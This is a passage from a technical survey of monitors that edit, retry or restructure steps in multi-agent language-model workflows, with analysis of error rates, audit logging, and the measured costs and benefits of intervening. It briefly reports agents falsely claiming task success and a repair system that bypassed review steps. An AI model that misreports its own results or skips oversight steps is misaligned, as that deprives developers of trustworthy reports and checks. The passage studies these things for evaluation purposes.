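Suppose the policy in the running example is that the reviewer receives only functions that return `True` exactly when the balance falls below zero at some point. A sound monitor never lets the reviewer receive `overdrawn` with the wrong line 6, whatever the coder writes. A transparent monitor does not interfere if the coder already wrote `return True`. The editor may rename `total` to `balance` if equivalent functions only have to give the same result for every list, but not if they must have the same text. Requiring the same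 text is safer when later messages refer to the variable by name.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. A monitor that blocks every message is sound under this policy, and one that does nothing is transparent. Even together, they require only that the monitor turn a bad run into one that satisfies the policy. The editor could replace the faulty `overdrawn` with a correct function of a completely different design, or send nothing, and still meet both conditions. An owner who wants the smallest correction has to specify that separately.

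A language-model editor guarantees neither condition. It is not sound because the model deciding whether the function is acceptable can be wrong, and the replacement function may contain a new error.

Transparency can fail even if every sentence the editor writes is true. Suppose the coder sends a correct function with a note that all amounts are in pence. The editor shortens the message and drops the note, and the tester then writes its tests in pounds. The same editor might keep the note on another run, so a single test on a good message is weak evidence of transparency.

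A monitor can meet both conditions when an ordinary program can decide whether a message satisfies the policy. For the rule that no message may contain an eight-digit number, the monitor can work as follows:

1. Check the original message, and release it unchanged if it passes.
2. If it fails, ask the editor for a replacement.
3. Check the replacement, and withhold the message if that fails too.

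This is sound and transparent whatever the editor writes, but only for the rule that the program checks. For example, an agent could still spell out an account number in words. Likewise, running `overdrawn` on ten lists would show only that it works for those ten.

### How small error rates add up

A transparent monitor never alters a good message, but a real editor alters some share of them, ε. False edits accumulate over a run in the same way as false alarms. If they are independent, the chance that a run of *n* good messages stays untouched is

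(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 5% and six messages, the chance that a good run goes unedited is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so roughly one good run in four contains at least one unnecessary edit.

The rate ε is the chance that the trigger fires on a good message multiplied by the chance that the resulting edit changes its content. If the trigger fires on 10% of good messages and the editor changes the content of half of those, ε is 5%. In the safety experiment by Chan and colleagues, the monitor rewrote every message, so ε depended entirely on how often the editor changed the content of good messages.

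Counting edited messages also understates the effect. If each agent builds on the message before, message *k* is the same as it would have been only if the editor altered none of the first *k*. The expected number of such messages in a run of six is

0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁶ ≈ 5.03

On average, the editor directly alters 0.3 messages per run, but almost one message per run differs from what it would have been without the editor. Many of these differences will be harmless. False edits may also cluster in certain tasks, which would leave more runs untouched and others with several false edits.

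### What to record about an edit

When the editor corrects line 6, the reviewer receives the new function under the coder's name. If the editor introduces a fault, an engineer who reads only the released messages will blame the coder. Any score of the coder's work based on those messages will also count the editor's corrections as the coder's own. A record of the edit could look like this:

```json
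{
  "message": 1,
  "author": "coder",
  "original": "line 6: return False",
  "released": "line 6: return True",
  "edited_by": "editor, prompt version 3",
  "reason": "wrong result when the balance falls below zero",
  "evidence": "overdrawn([10, -25]) returned False",
  "received_by": ["reviewer"],
  "told_about_edit": ["coder"]
}
```

A record of an edit should contain the full text of the response before and after the edit, the point in the run where the edit took place, and enough saved state to return there. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, wanted to replay failed runs from published collections, but logs of agents' messages were not enough. They had to collect new runs and save extra information, such as the context sent to each model and the browsing history of web agents.

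The reason and the evidence need separate fields because a language model can give a plausible reason for a bad edit. An engineer can reproduce evidence such as test output.

The last two fields distinguish agents that received the edited text from agents that were told about the edit. Telling the coder prevents it from restoring the fault when someone asks for a new version. Telling the reviewer is less clearly useful, because a notice could draw attention to the changed line or, like the false comment about a corrected bug, make the reviewer less critical. If the monitor edits the workflow's final answer, the user also has an interest in knowing, because no agent in the team wrote the edited text.

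Ferrando's system records each intervention and its outcome as its own event. It also keeps rejected requests in the audit record, separate from completed actions, so that readers don't mistake a blocked action for one that took place. Writing these records to a file added less than 0.09 milliseconds per operation, which is too little to justify leaving them out. Privacy may still be a reason to restrict them, because if a monitor removes account numbers from messages, its store of originals will contain every number it removed.

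### Changing the workflow during a run

Some faults are not in any message. If nobody in the team has the job of checking how `overdrawn` handles an empty list, there may be no wrong statement for an editor to correct. A monitor can deal with this by changing the steps that remain. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Gate*, trained a model to do so for workflows without loops. After each agent finishes and before any other agent reads the output, the model chooses one of six actions:

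| Action | Effect | Training penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Continue unchanged | 0 |
| Annotate | Keep the output and add a diagnosis for later agents | 0.03 |
| Guide | Add an instruction to one later agent | 0.03 |
| Retry | Run the current agent again | 0.08 |
| Insert | Add a new step before a later agent | 0.10 |
| Backtrack | Rerun an earlier agent and the completed steps that depended on it | 0.12 |

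The model may intervene only once per run. Inserting a step changes the workflow's connections and backtracking changes its order, so MAS-Gate loses guarantees that editing finished responses in a fixed chain would keep. But annotating a message preserves the original more faithfully than rewriting it.

During training, the system completes each run with and without the intervention and calculates

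reward = (*c*′ − *c*) + 0.1 × (*I*′ − *I*) − penalty

*c* is the score for the outcome, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *I* is an average score for the agents' contributions, based on whether their outputs raise the probability a language model gives to the correct answer. Marked symbols are the values with the intervention. Leaving aside the small middle term, a retry earns 0.92 if it makes a failing run succeed, −0.08 if it doesn't change the outcome and −1.08 if it makes a successful run fail. Keeping the run unchanged earns 0. The reward therefore encourages transparency but does not guarantee it.

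In one example, agents had to find out who had helped a monorail's owner with its bond financing. The first agent found the owner but not the financing. Without an intervention, the next agent named the wrong government body. When the model instead had the first agent retry, that agent reported that the State of Nevada had helped, and the later agents answered correctly. An editor without a search tool could have supplied that fact only from memory. The intervention record contains the action and the agent's name but no reason for the retry.

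Across six benchmarks, MAS-Gate scored an average of 47.9%, compared with 42.4% for AgentDropoutV2. Two general-purpose models that chose from the same six actions without MAS-Gate's training averaged about 34%. The comparison doesn't include the same workflows with no intervention, so it cannot show how much MAS-Gate improved them or whether the general-purpose models made them worse.

Training used eight H100 GPUs and needed thousands of tasks with known answers. The system could make up to four extra agent calls per run. It must control the software that schedules agents and be able to rerun them safely. Lin, Wang and colleagues left out one benchmark with many rounds of tool use because they could not readily produce matching runs with and without an intervention.

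*MAS²* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and lets a model rewrite the workflow's program. One model designs a workflow for each task, a second assigns language models to its roles, and a third, the rectifier, repairs the program during the run. The rectifier acts when a step fails outright or the run exceeds its budget, so it can respond to a crash, which leaves no message to edit. But it would not react to the faulty `overdrawn`, which runs without an error.

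The two published repairs show the risks of this approach. In one workflow, a step that chose between three candidate programs crashed. The rectifier added a check that falls back on the first candidate if the choice comes back empty, but the check comes after the call that crashed, so the same error would stop the program before the check ran. In the other workflow, two review steps returned badly formatted output, and the rectifier bypassed them, so the workflow could finish but without its reviews. In the coder's chain, the equivalent repair would send an unreviewed function to the tester.

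Removing the rectifier lowered scores by 3.5 points on a set of programming problems and 6.6 on a set of mathematics problems, so its repairs seem useful overall. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report costs only for the whole system, so the rectifier's share isn't clear. An owner also can't rely as much on having tested the workflow, because the program that finishes a run may differ from the one that passed the tests.

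### Repairing the workflow between runs

A repair made after a run can use the whole record, including the outcome. DoVer divides a failed run into trials, each of which starts with a new plan. For each trial, a language model proposes where the error occurred and edits the plan or an instruction from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. DoVer then restores the run at that point and continues with the edit. It repeats this three times to allow for random variation.

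These reruns succeeded 17.6% of the time on two sets of difficult web and research tasks, 27.5% on a set of easier ones, and 49.0% on the GSMPlus mathematics problems. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that revise a run from its end. Neither method fixed any of 26 failed tasks, but neither restarted the run from the middle. Since a restart alone fixed many failed GSMPlus runs in the *MASIF* experiment, much of DoVer's success on those problems may come from the restart rather than the edit.

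DoVer edits messages, as a live monitor does, so its advantages are hindsight and the chance to test several corrections. It also reveals faults that no message can fix. Outside GSMPlus, 29% to 67% of trials were inconclusive, often because an agent could not carry out the new instruction. One edit told a web agent to go straight to the bottom of a page, but the agent could scroll only one screen at a time. After Ma and colleagues added a tool for this and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three tasks that had been inconclusive.

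Failed tasks outside GSMPlus averaged 2.5 to 4 trials each, so testing every trial in a task took about 8 to 12 partial reruns. The developer also has to add checkpoints to the framework and needs to know that the run failed. A user who has already received a wrong answer benefits only if someone sends a new one.

Other tools help developers correct the prompts and code that cause repeated failures. Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFixer*, built 15 tools that detect faults and two that look for their causes, then applied them to CUGA, a multi-agent system from IBM. They found contradictory examples in prompts and mismatched field names, such as `applications` where the next step expected `available_apps`. A developer can fix that name once, whereas a message editor would have to correct it every time.

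The team revised the prompts and tested them on 204 web tasks with three models. The average success rate rose by three or four points for each model, though a few tasks that had succeeded began to fail. The main drawback is the time it takes developers. Detection rates ranged from 64% to 88%, and many of the faults were too minor to stop a run, so someone still had to decide what to fix.

*PROTEA* (Kawamura, Waki and Tateno, 2026) is a system for finding the right prompt to change. A developer often knows the correct final answer but not what each agent should have written. PROTEA works backwards from the answer to produce an expected output for each agent, compares it with the actual output and suggests a new prompt. The developer can edit or reject the suggestion, and the system then reruns the workflow on saved test cases. It keeps earlier prompts, so the developer can undo a change.

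In a workflow at Sony that inspects documents, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 83.9%. In another workflow, the share of requests with a suitable item among the top five recommendations rose from 30% to 38%. The document test used only several dozen documents, and Kawamura and colleagues do not describe a separate test set, so some of the gain may come from fitting the prompts to those cases. PROTEA needs a good test suite and has to run it repeatedly. The current version does not handle loops, so it cannot be used on the group chat described earlier. Six developers who tried it asked for, among other things, clearer records of where each change came from.

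A live monitor can supply some of the evidence for these repairs. If it records that the editor corrected the coder's return values 40 times in a month, the developer has a good reason to write a new prompt and 40 cases to test it on.

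## When stepping in helps and when it harms

A monitor that corrects a coding agent 40 times in a month may still leave the workflow worse off, because some of its edits will break runs that would have succeeded. A developer can measure how often the monitor helps and how often it harms by running the same tasks with and without it and comparing each pair of results. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak et al., 2026) uses such comparisons to work out when intervening is worthwhile.

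### The break-even failure rate

Each pair of runs has one of four outcomes. The letters stand for the number of pairs with each outcome:

| | Fails with monitor | Succeeds with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without monitor | *A* | *C* (recoveries) |
| Succeeds without monitor | *B* (disruptions) | *D* |

If *N* is the total number of pairs, three rates describe the monitor's effect:

- The failure rate without the monitor is *p* = (*A* + *C*) / *N*.
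- The recovery rate is *r* = *C* / (*A* + *C*).
- The disruption rate is *d* = *B* / (*B* + *D*).

The monitor adds *C* successes and removes *B*, so the success rate changes by

(*C* − *B*) / *N* = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

The change is positive if

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. For example, if *r* and *d* are equal, the monitor helps only a workflow that fails more than half the time.

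In a pilot on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated text world, an agent running on Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. Intervening rescued 12% of the failing runs and broke 56% of the successful ones. The break-even failure rate is 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%, and the agent failed more often than that, so intervention should help. The expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. The loss from broken runs is small because only 11% of runs succeeded without intervention.

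A workflow that already succeeds 90% of the time is much harder to improve. The monitor raises the success rate only if 0.1*r* > 0.9*d*, where *r* is the share of failures it rescues and *d* is the share of good runs it breaks, so *r* must be more than nine times *d*. If the monitor breaks 5% of good runs, it has to rescue more than 45% of the failures. If it breaks more than 11%, even rescuing every failure would not make up for it.

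A total score shows only the net change. SupervisorAgent left accuracy on GAIA unchanged at 50.91%, the Inspector changed one fault-free team's score by 0.2 points, and AgentDropoutV2 solved 45 more mathematics problems out of 3,048. Each result could come from a few changed runs or from many whose gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

### An accurate predictor that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) to predict whether an agent's run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it would give a random example from a failing run a higher failure score than a random example from a successful run 94% of the time. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

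When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run. Vasudev and colleagues tested four variants, using each method with the predictor's raw probabilities and with adjusted ones. HotPotQA consists of questions that require facts from several articles.

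| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success without intervention | Success with intervention, across variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.0% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
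| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No variant improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 points on HotPotQA even with the best variant. The largest gain on ALFWorld was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B with the warning. If intervention had no effect, a gain that large would occur by chance 1.4% of the time. That figure may not account for the four variants tested, and correcting for them would raise it to 5.6%. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as evidence of the effect's direction, not as a precise estimate of its size.

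Much of the harm came from interrupting agents that already had the answer. Every disruption that Vasudev and colleagues traced began with an intervention in the first two steps of a run where the agent would have answered correctly straight away. When asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, one agent had the right answer, "gweilo", at once, but returned Chinese characters after three interventions. Repeated interventions also used up the agents' limited number of steps. On HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer in 3.3% of runs without intervention and 46.1% with it.

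Forbidding early interventions recovered 2 to 3 points in such cases. On ALFWorld, however, waiting until after the fifth step to intervene removed Qwen-3-8B's gain, so a fixed delay isn't a general solution.

Vasudev and colleagues also tested whether a better trigger would have prevented the losses on HotPotQA. Qwen-3-8B's success rate was 57.0% with no intervention, 51.0% when the predictor triggered interventions, and 49.0% with equally frequent interventions at random steps. The monitored agent did worse than the unmonitored one at all six thresholds tested, from 40% to 90%. A predictor with 14 billion parameters was no more accurate, probably because the training data was too limited. When the agent's own model wrote a more specific warning, Qwen-3-8B's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Small differences between these tests are unreliable,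 since the same variant with Qwen-3-8B scored 51.0% in one and 54.7% in another.

The published counts of recoveries and disruptions do not match these results. For MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA and GAIA, the paper lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, which would leave the score almost unchanged. Elsewhere it gives a ratio of 7.3 disruptions per recovery. The success rates are better evidence because the paper reports them for each set of runs.

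### What a perfect predictor could add

To find the most that better prediction could achieve, Vasudev and colleagues counted the effect of undoing and retrying only in runs that failed without it. They compared this with running each HotPotQA task twice and always choosing the better run:

| Agent's model | No intervention | Perfect predictor | Perfect choice between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
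| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

A perfect predictor never interrupts a good run, so *d* is zero and the gain is *pr*. Qwen-3-8B failed on 43% of tasks and gained 7.7 points, so intervention rescued about 18% of its failures. The other 82% still failed, even though the system intervened only in runs that were going to fail. Better prediction cannot rescue those runs, but a better correction might, so the ceiling applies to undoing and retrying, not to intervention in general.

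The last column suggests that the intervention contributed little even to the 18%, because rerunning failed tasks without it rescued more of them. For Qwen-3-8B, a second run succeeded on about 26% of the tasks that the first run failed. For MiniMax-M2.1, a second run succeeded on about 31%, compared with 11% for intervention.

The paper gives the ceiling as 4 to 8 points in its introduction and 1 to 3 points in its conclusion. The higher range matches the gains from a perfect predictor on HotPotQA. The conclusion attributes the lower range to the perfect-predictor analysis, but it roughly matches the real predictor's best gains on ALFWorld, 0.5 to 2.8 points. The lower range cannot be the ceiling for ALFWorld if the pilot's rates are right, because they give almost 11 points (0.89 × 0.12).

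### How much a 50-task pilot can establish

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring *p*, *r* and *d* in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks and deploying the monitor only if *p* exceeds the break-even rate by a safety margin. But a workflow with few successes gives little information about *d*.

The ALFWorld rates are consistent with 150 pairs of runs, three for each of 50 tasks. Without intervention, 16 runs succeeded, and nine of those failed with it. Of the 134 runs that failed without intervention, 16 succeeded with it. An exact 95% confidence interval for nine out of 16 is 30% to 80%, so the break-even rate could be anywhere from 71% to 87%, even if *r* is exactly 12%. The uncertainty is greater than this because three runs of the same task are not independent. A team that ran each task once would have about five successes. If three of them failed with the monitor, the interval for *d* would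 be 15% to 95%.

The formula's 4.5-point gain is calculated from the pilot's own counts, so the pilot's measured gain does not independently confirm it. The pilot had 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions in 150 runs, a net gain of seven runs, or 4.7 points. The small difference comes from rounding. If recoveries and disruptions were equally likely, 25 changed runs would split at least this unevenly about 23% of the time.

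The full set of 202 tasks is a better test than the pilot. The agent failed on 94% of them, so the pilot's rates predict a gain of about 8 points. Undoing and retrying did improve the score, but by only 1.1 points with the adjusted probabilities and 2.1 with the raw ones.

Agents' results also vary from run to run without any intervention, and the pilot's rates include this variation. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs by multi-agent teams on web tasks three times each without a monitor, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. In that test, a monitor that did nothing would have had a disruption rate of 52%, close to the pilot's 56%.

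Let *r*₀ and *d*₀ be the recovery and disruption rates between two unmonitored runs. On average both runs succeed equally often, so the changes in each direction balance:

*pr*₀ = (1 − *p*)*d*₀

It follows that *d*₀ / (*r*₀ + *d*₀) = *p*, so a monitor that does nothing has a break-even rate equal to the workflow's failure rate. Subtracting the ordinary variation gives

change in success = *p*(*r* − *r*₀) − (1 − *p*)(*d* − *d*₀)

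The total is unchanged, but the rates now describe the monitor's own effect, which matters when a developer applies them to another workflow. The pilot's raw rates would predict a loss of 49 points in a workflow that succeeds 90% of the time, even though chance may have caused most of the disruptions behind that figure.

A rough formula gives the number of independent pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a net change Δ at the usual 5% significance level, if a share *q* of pairs changes in either direction:

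*n* ≈ 7.85 × *q* / Δ²

With the pilot's values, *q* = 0.167 and Δ = 0.047, this gives about 600 pairs. About 46 pairs are enough to detect a loss of 26 points, even if 40% of them change. A 50-task pilot can therefore detect a collapse like MiniMax-M2.1's but is much too small to confirm a modest gain.

For a workflow that already succeeds 90% of the time, the difficulty is ruling out rare harm from the monitor. A 50-task pilot would have about 45 successes. Even if the monitor disrupted none of them, the upper 95% limit for the disruption rate *d* would be 6.4%. At that rate, the monitor would have to rescue 58% of failures to break even.

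### Corrections that supply a fix

Vasudev and colleagues used a warning that asked the agent to reconsider because its action might lead to failure, but didn't identify a mistake. Undoing an action likewise gave the agent another attempt without showing it what to do differently. All the agents worked alone. In the coder's chain, by contrast, an editor supplies the fix, and the reviewer has no earlier answer to abandon. The formula still applies because it depends only on counts of outcomes, but *r* and *d* could be very different.

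More informative corrections seem to rescue more runs. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) blocked tool calls that contained details the user had never given, such as an invented date. With the same detector, agents recovered 24% of the time after a bare error message and 37% of the time after a message that identified the invented detail. Wrongly blocked calls also fell from 9.4% to 2.9% with the more specific message.

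Luan and colleagues tested interventions on 536 failed multi-agent runs. Their system restored each run at a suspicious step and added an instruction that addressed the problem found there, such as an ignored requirement. One such intervention repaired 20.1% of the failures, compared with 3.7% for an intervention at a random step and 6.9% for up to three complete reruns. The experiment did not separate the benefit of choosing the right step from that of the instruction. It also covered only failed runs, so it could not measure how often intervening disrupts runs that would otherwise succeed.

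In the *MASIF* experiment, a stronger model replaced faulty steps. For the MetaGPT team on multiple-choice questions, the recovery rate was 46.2% and the disruption rate was 6.3% after subtracting the control. The break-even failure rate is therefore 12%, far below the 82% in the ALFWorld pilot. A live monitor would probably do worse because it would have no ready-made list of errors.

Corrections with useful content can still do harm. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) examine the main claim of *The Intervention Paradox* on a much larger scale. They tried four kinds of correction, including advice based on past failures and a next action chosen by a stronger model. They applied each kind at every step but the last of 1,864 single-agent runs, which produced about 82,000 continuations. On AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated apps, a correction at a random step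 lowered the success rate of previously successful runs by up to 14 points for one agent and 32 for the other.

Li and colleagues then trained a monitor, VoS, to estimate how much a correction would help at each step. They also used training data to choose a limit, between 5% and 30%, on the share of successful runs it should interrupt. This limits *d*, because the monitor can only disrupt runs it interrupts. Using VoS during runs raised scores in all six combinations of agent and benchmark, by an average of 6.9 points. Yet on AppWorld, its signals separated failing from successful runs with an AUROC of at most 0.73, well below the 0.94 of the predictor that did so much harm. One agent's score fell by 9.9 points when every AppWorld run was corrected once.

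In runs that a correction could rescue, the most helpful corrections came in the middle of the run, while the first error usually came in the last third. A monitor that waits for a visible mistake may therefore act too late.

Other evidence favours waiting. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. The share corrected ranged from a third to two thirds, depending on the agent and tasks. A monitor between agents has less time to wait, since the reviewer starts work as soon as it receives the coder's function. But the monitor could still wait for the coder's final message before stepping in.

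A rescue may also have little to do with what the correction contains. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, gave agents an outdated observation and later looked up the current one for them. This rescued ten of 67 tasks. When the system performed the same lookup but hid the result from the agent, it still rescued eight of those ten. Adding a step may have been enough to change what the agents did next.

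### Testing a monitor before deployment

A developer can first run the monitor on live messages, recording the edits it would make but releasing the originals, and then compare its decisions with the outcomes of the runs. If a workflow succeeds 90% of the time and the monitor would edit messages in 2% of the successful runs, its edits can lower the success rate by at most 1.8 points. If it would edit messages in a quarter of the failing runs, its edits can raise the rate by at most 2.5 points. *RESCUE* (2026), a method for testing robot monitors, goes further by restoring the state at an alarm and trying each available intervention from there.

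The next stage is to run each task twice without the monitor and once with it. Suppose the first unmonitored run succeeds on 180 of 200 tasks. In the second unmonitored run, ten of those 180 fail and ten of the other 20 succeed. With the monitor, 12 of the 180 fail and 14 of the 20 succeed. Without the second unmonitored run, the monitor would seem to rescue 70% of failures and break 7% of successes. Subtracting the ordinary variation between the unmonitored runs leaves four tasks rescued and two broken, a net gain of one percentage point.

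A further run could include a dummy edit, which rewords a message without correcting it. If the dummy edit helps as much as the real one, the corrections are not causing the improvement. Starting both versions from a state saved just before the edit also reduces random variation, because they share everything up to that point.

These trials should use the agents that will run in production. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) chose corrections for failed ALFWorld runs by testing how well different models continued from them. Choosing corrections for Qwen2.5-7B by testing them on the larger Qwen2.5-14B lowered the chance of success by 25 points compared with testing on the 7B model. Even testing on a version of the same agent after one round of further training led to a loss of 55 to 60 points. A developer should therefore repeat the pilot after a model update.

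Rare faults may not appear in a pilot, so the developer also needs to plant some. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes AgentChaos, a tool that alters the responses agents get from their models. In the coder's chain, the developer could change a return value in some functions and leave others intact. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) similarly pairs runs containing planted faults with fault-free runs in five multi-agent systems.

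Developers should report a monitor's results on faulty and fault-free runs separately, because planted faults in tests are usually far more common than real faults in use. Xiao and colleagues built a selective monitor that raised success from 70.3% to 73.3% across 300 runs, rescuing 11 runs that would have failed and disrupting two that would have succeeded. Three quarters of the runs had a planted fault. The monitor raised success on those runs by an average of 4 percentage points and never intervened in the others. If only one run in ten had a fault, the overall gain would be about 0.4 points.

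Evaluations of a monitor should mainly count usable final results. In tests by Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, a monitor that returned only an error message raised the share of correct details in completed tool calls from 49.7% to 66.1%. But the share of required details that the agents supplied fell from 54.8% to 41.9%. A count of blocked errors would have favoured this monitor even though the agents completed less of the work.

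The developer also has to check the result itself, since an agent's report may be wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that on AppWorld, agents that explicitly signal completion wrongly claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Language-model judges tended to accept the same confident wording. For `overdrawn`, the test should run the function on lists with known answers, including `[10, -25]`.

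### Choosing among finished runs

A developer can also let the workflow finish more than once and choose the best result, which avoids interrupting any run. Let *c* be the share of tasks on which exactly one of two runs succeeds, and *a* the chance that the chooser picks that run. The gain over a single run is

*c*(*a* − ½)

Picking at random gains nothing, and a chooser that is right less than half the time lowers the score. For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the 11-point gain from a perfect choice implies that *c* is 22%. A chooser that is right 70% of the time would gain 4.4 points.

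Vasudev and colleagues recommend this approach when *d* is greater than *r*, but their choosers did poorly. When one run of a task succeeded and another failed, their predictor picked the successful run in seven of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and two of eight for Qwen-3-8B. These samples are too small to show whether the predictor did better than chance.

Later models for choosing among attempts have done better. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) presents Scout, a four-billion-parameter model that scores several attempts at a task and keeps the best. The attempts it chose solved 90.2% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts and 81.8% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software issues, the figures were closer, at 78.0%, 75.8% and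 75.6%. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) reports that extra attempts helped only when the judge could distinguish success from plausible failure. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) compares the scores for a single run, the chosen run and a perfect choice, which shows how much a better chooser could still raise the score.

Choosing among runs doesn't help if the coding agent makes the same mistake in every run. It also comes too late to stop a harmful action, and each run may send emails or make payments unless the developer gives it a separate copy of the environment. Where those problems don't arise, a fair comparison would give the unmonitored workflow as many model calls as the monitored one. AgentDropoutV2 needs at least 42 extra model calls to check a run of six messages. If each agent calls its model once per message, those calls would be enough for seven more complete runs.
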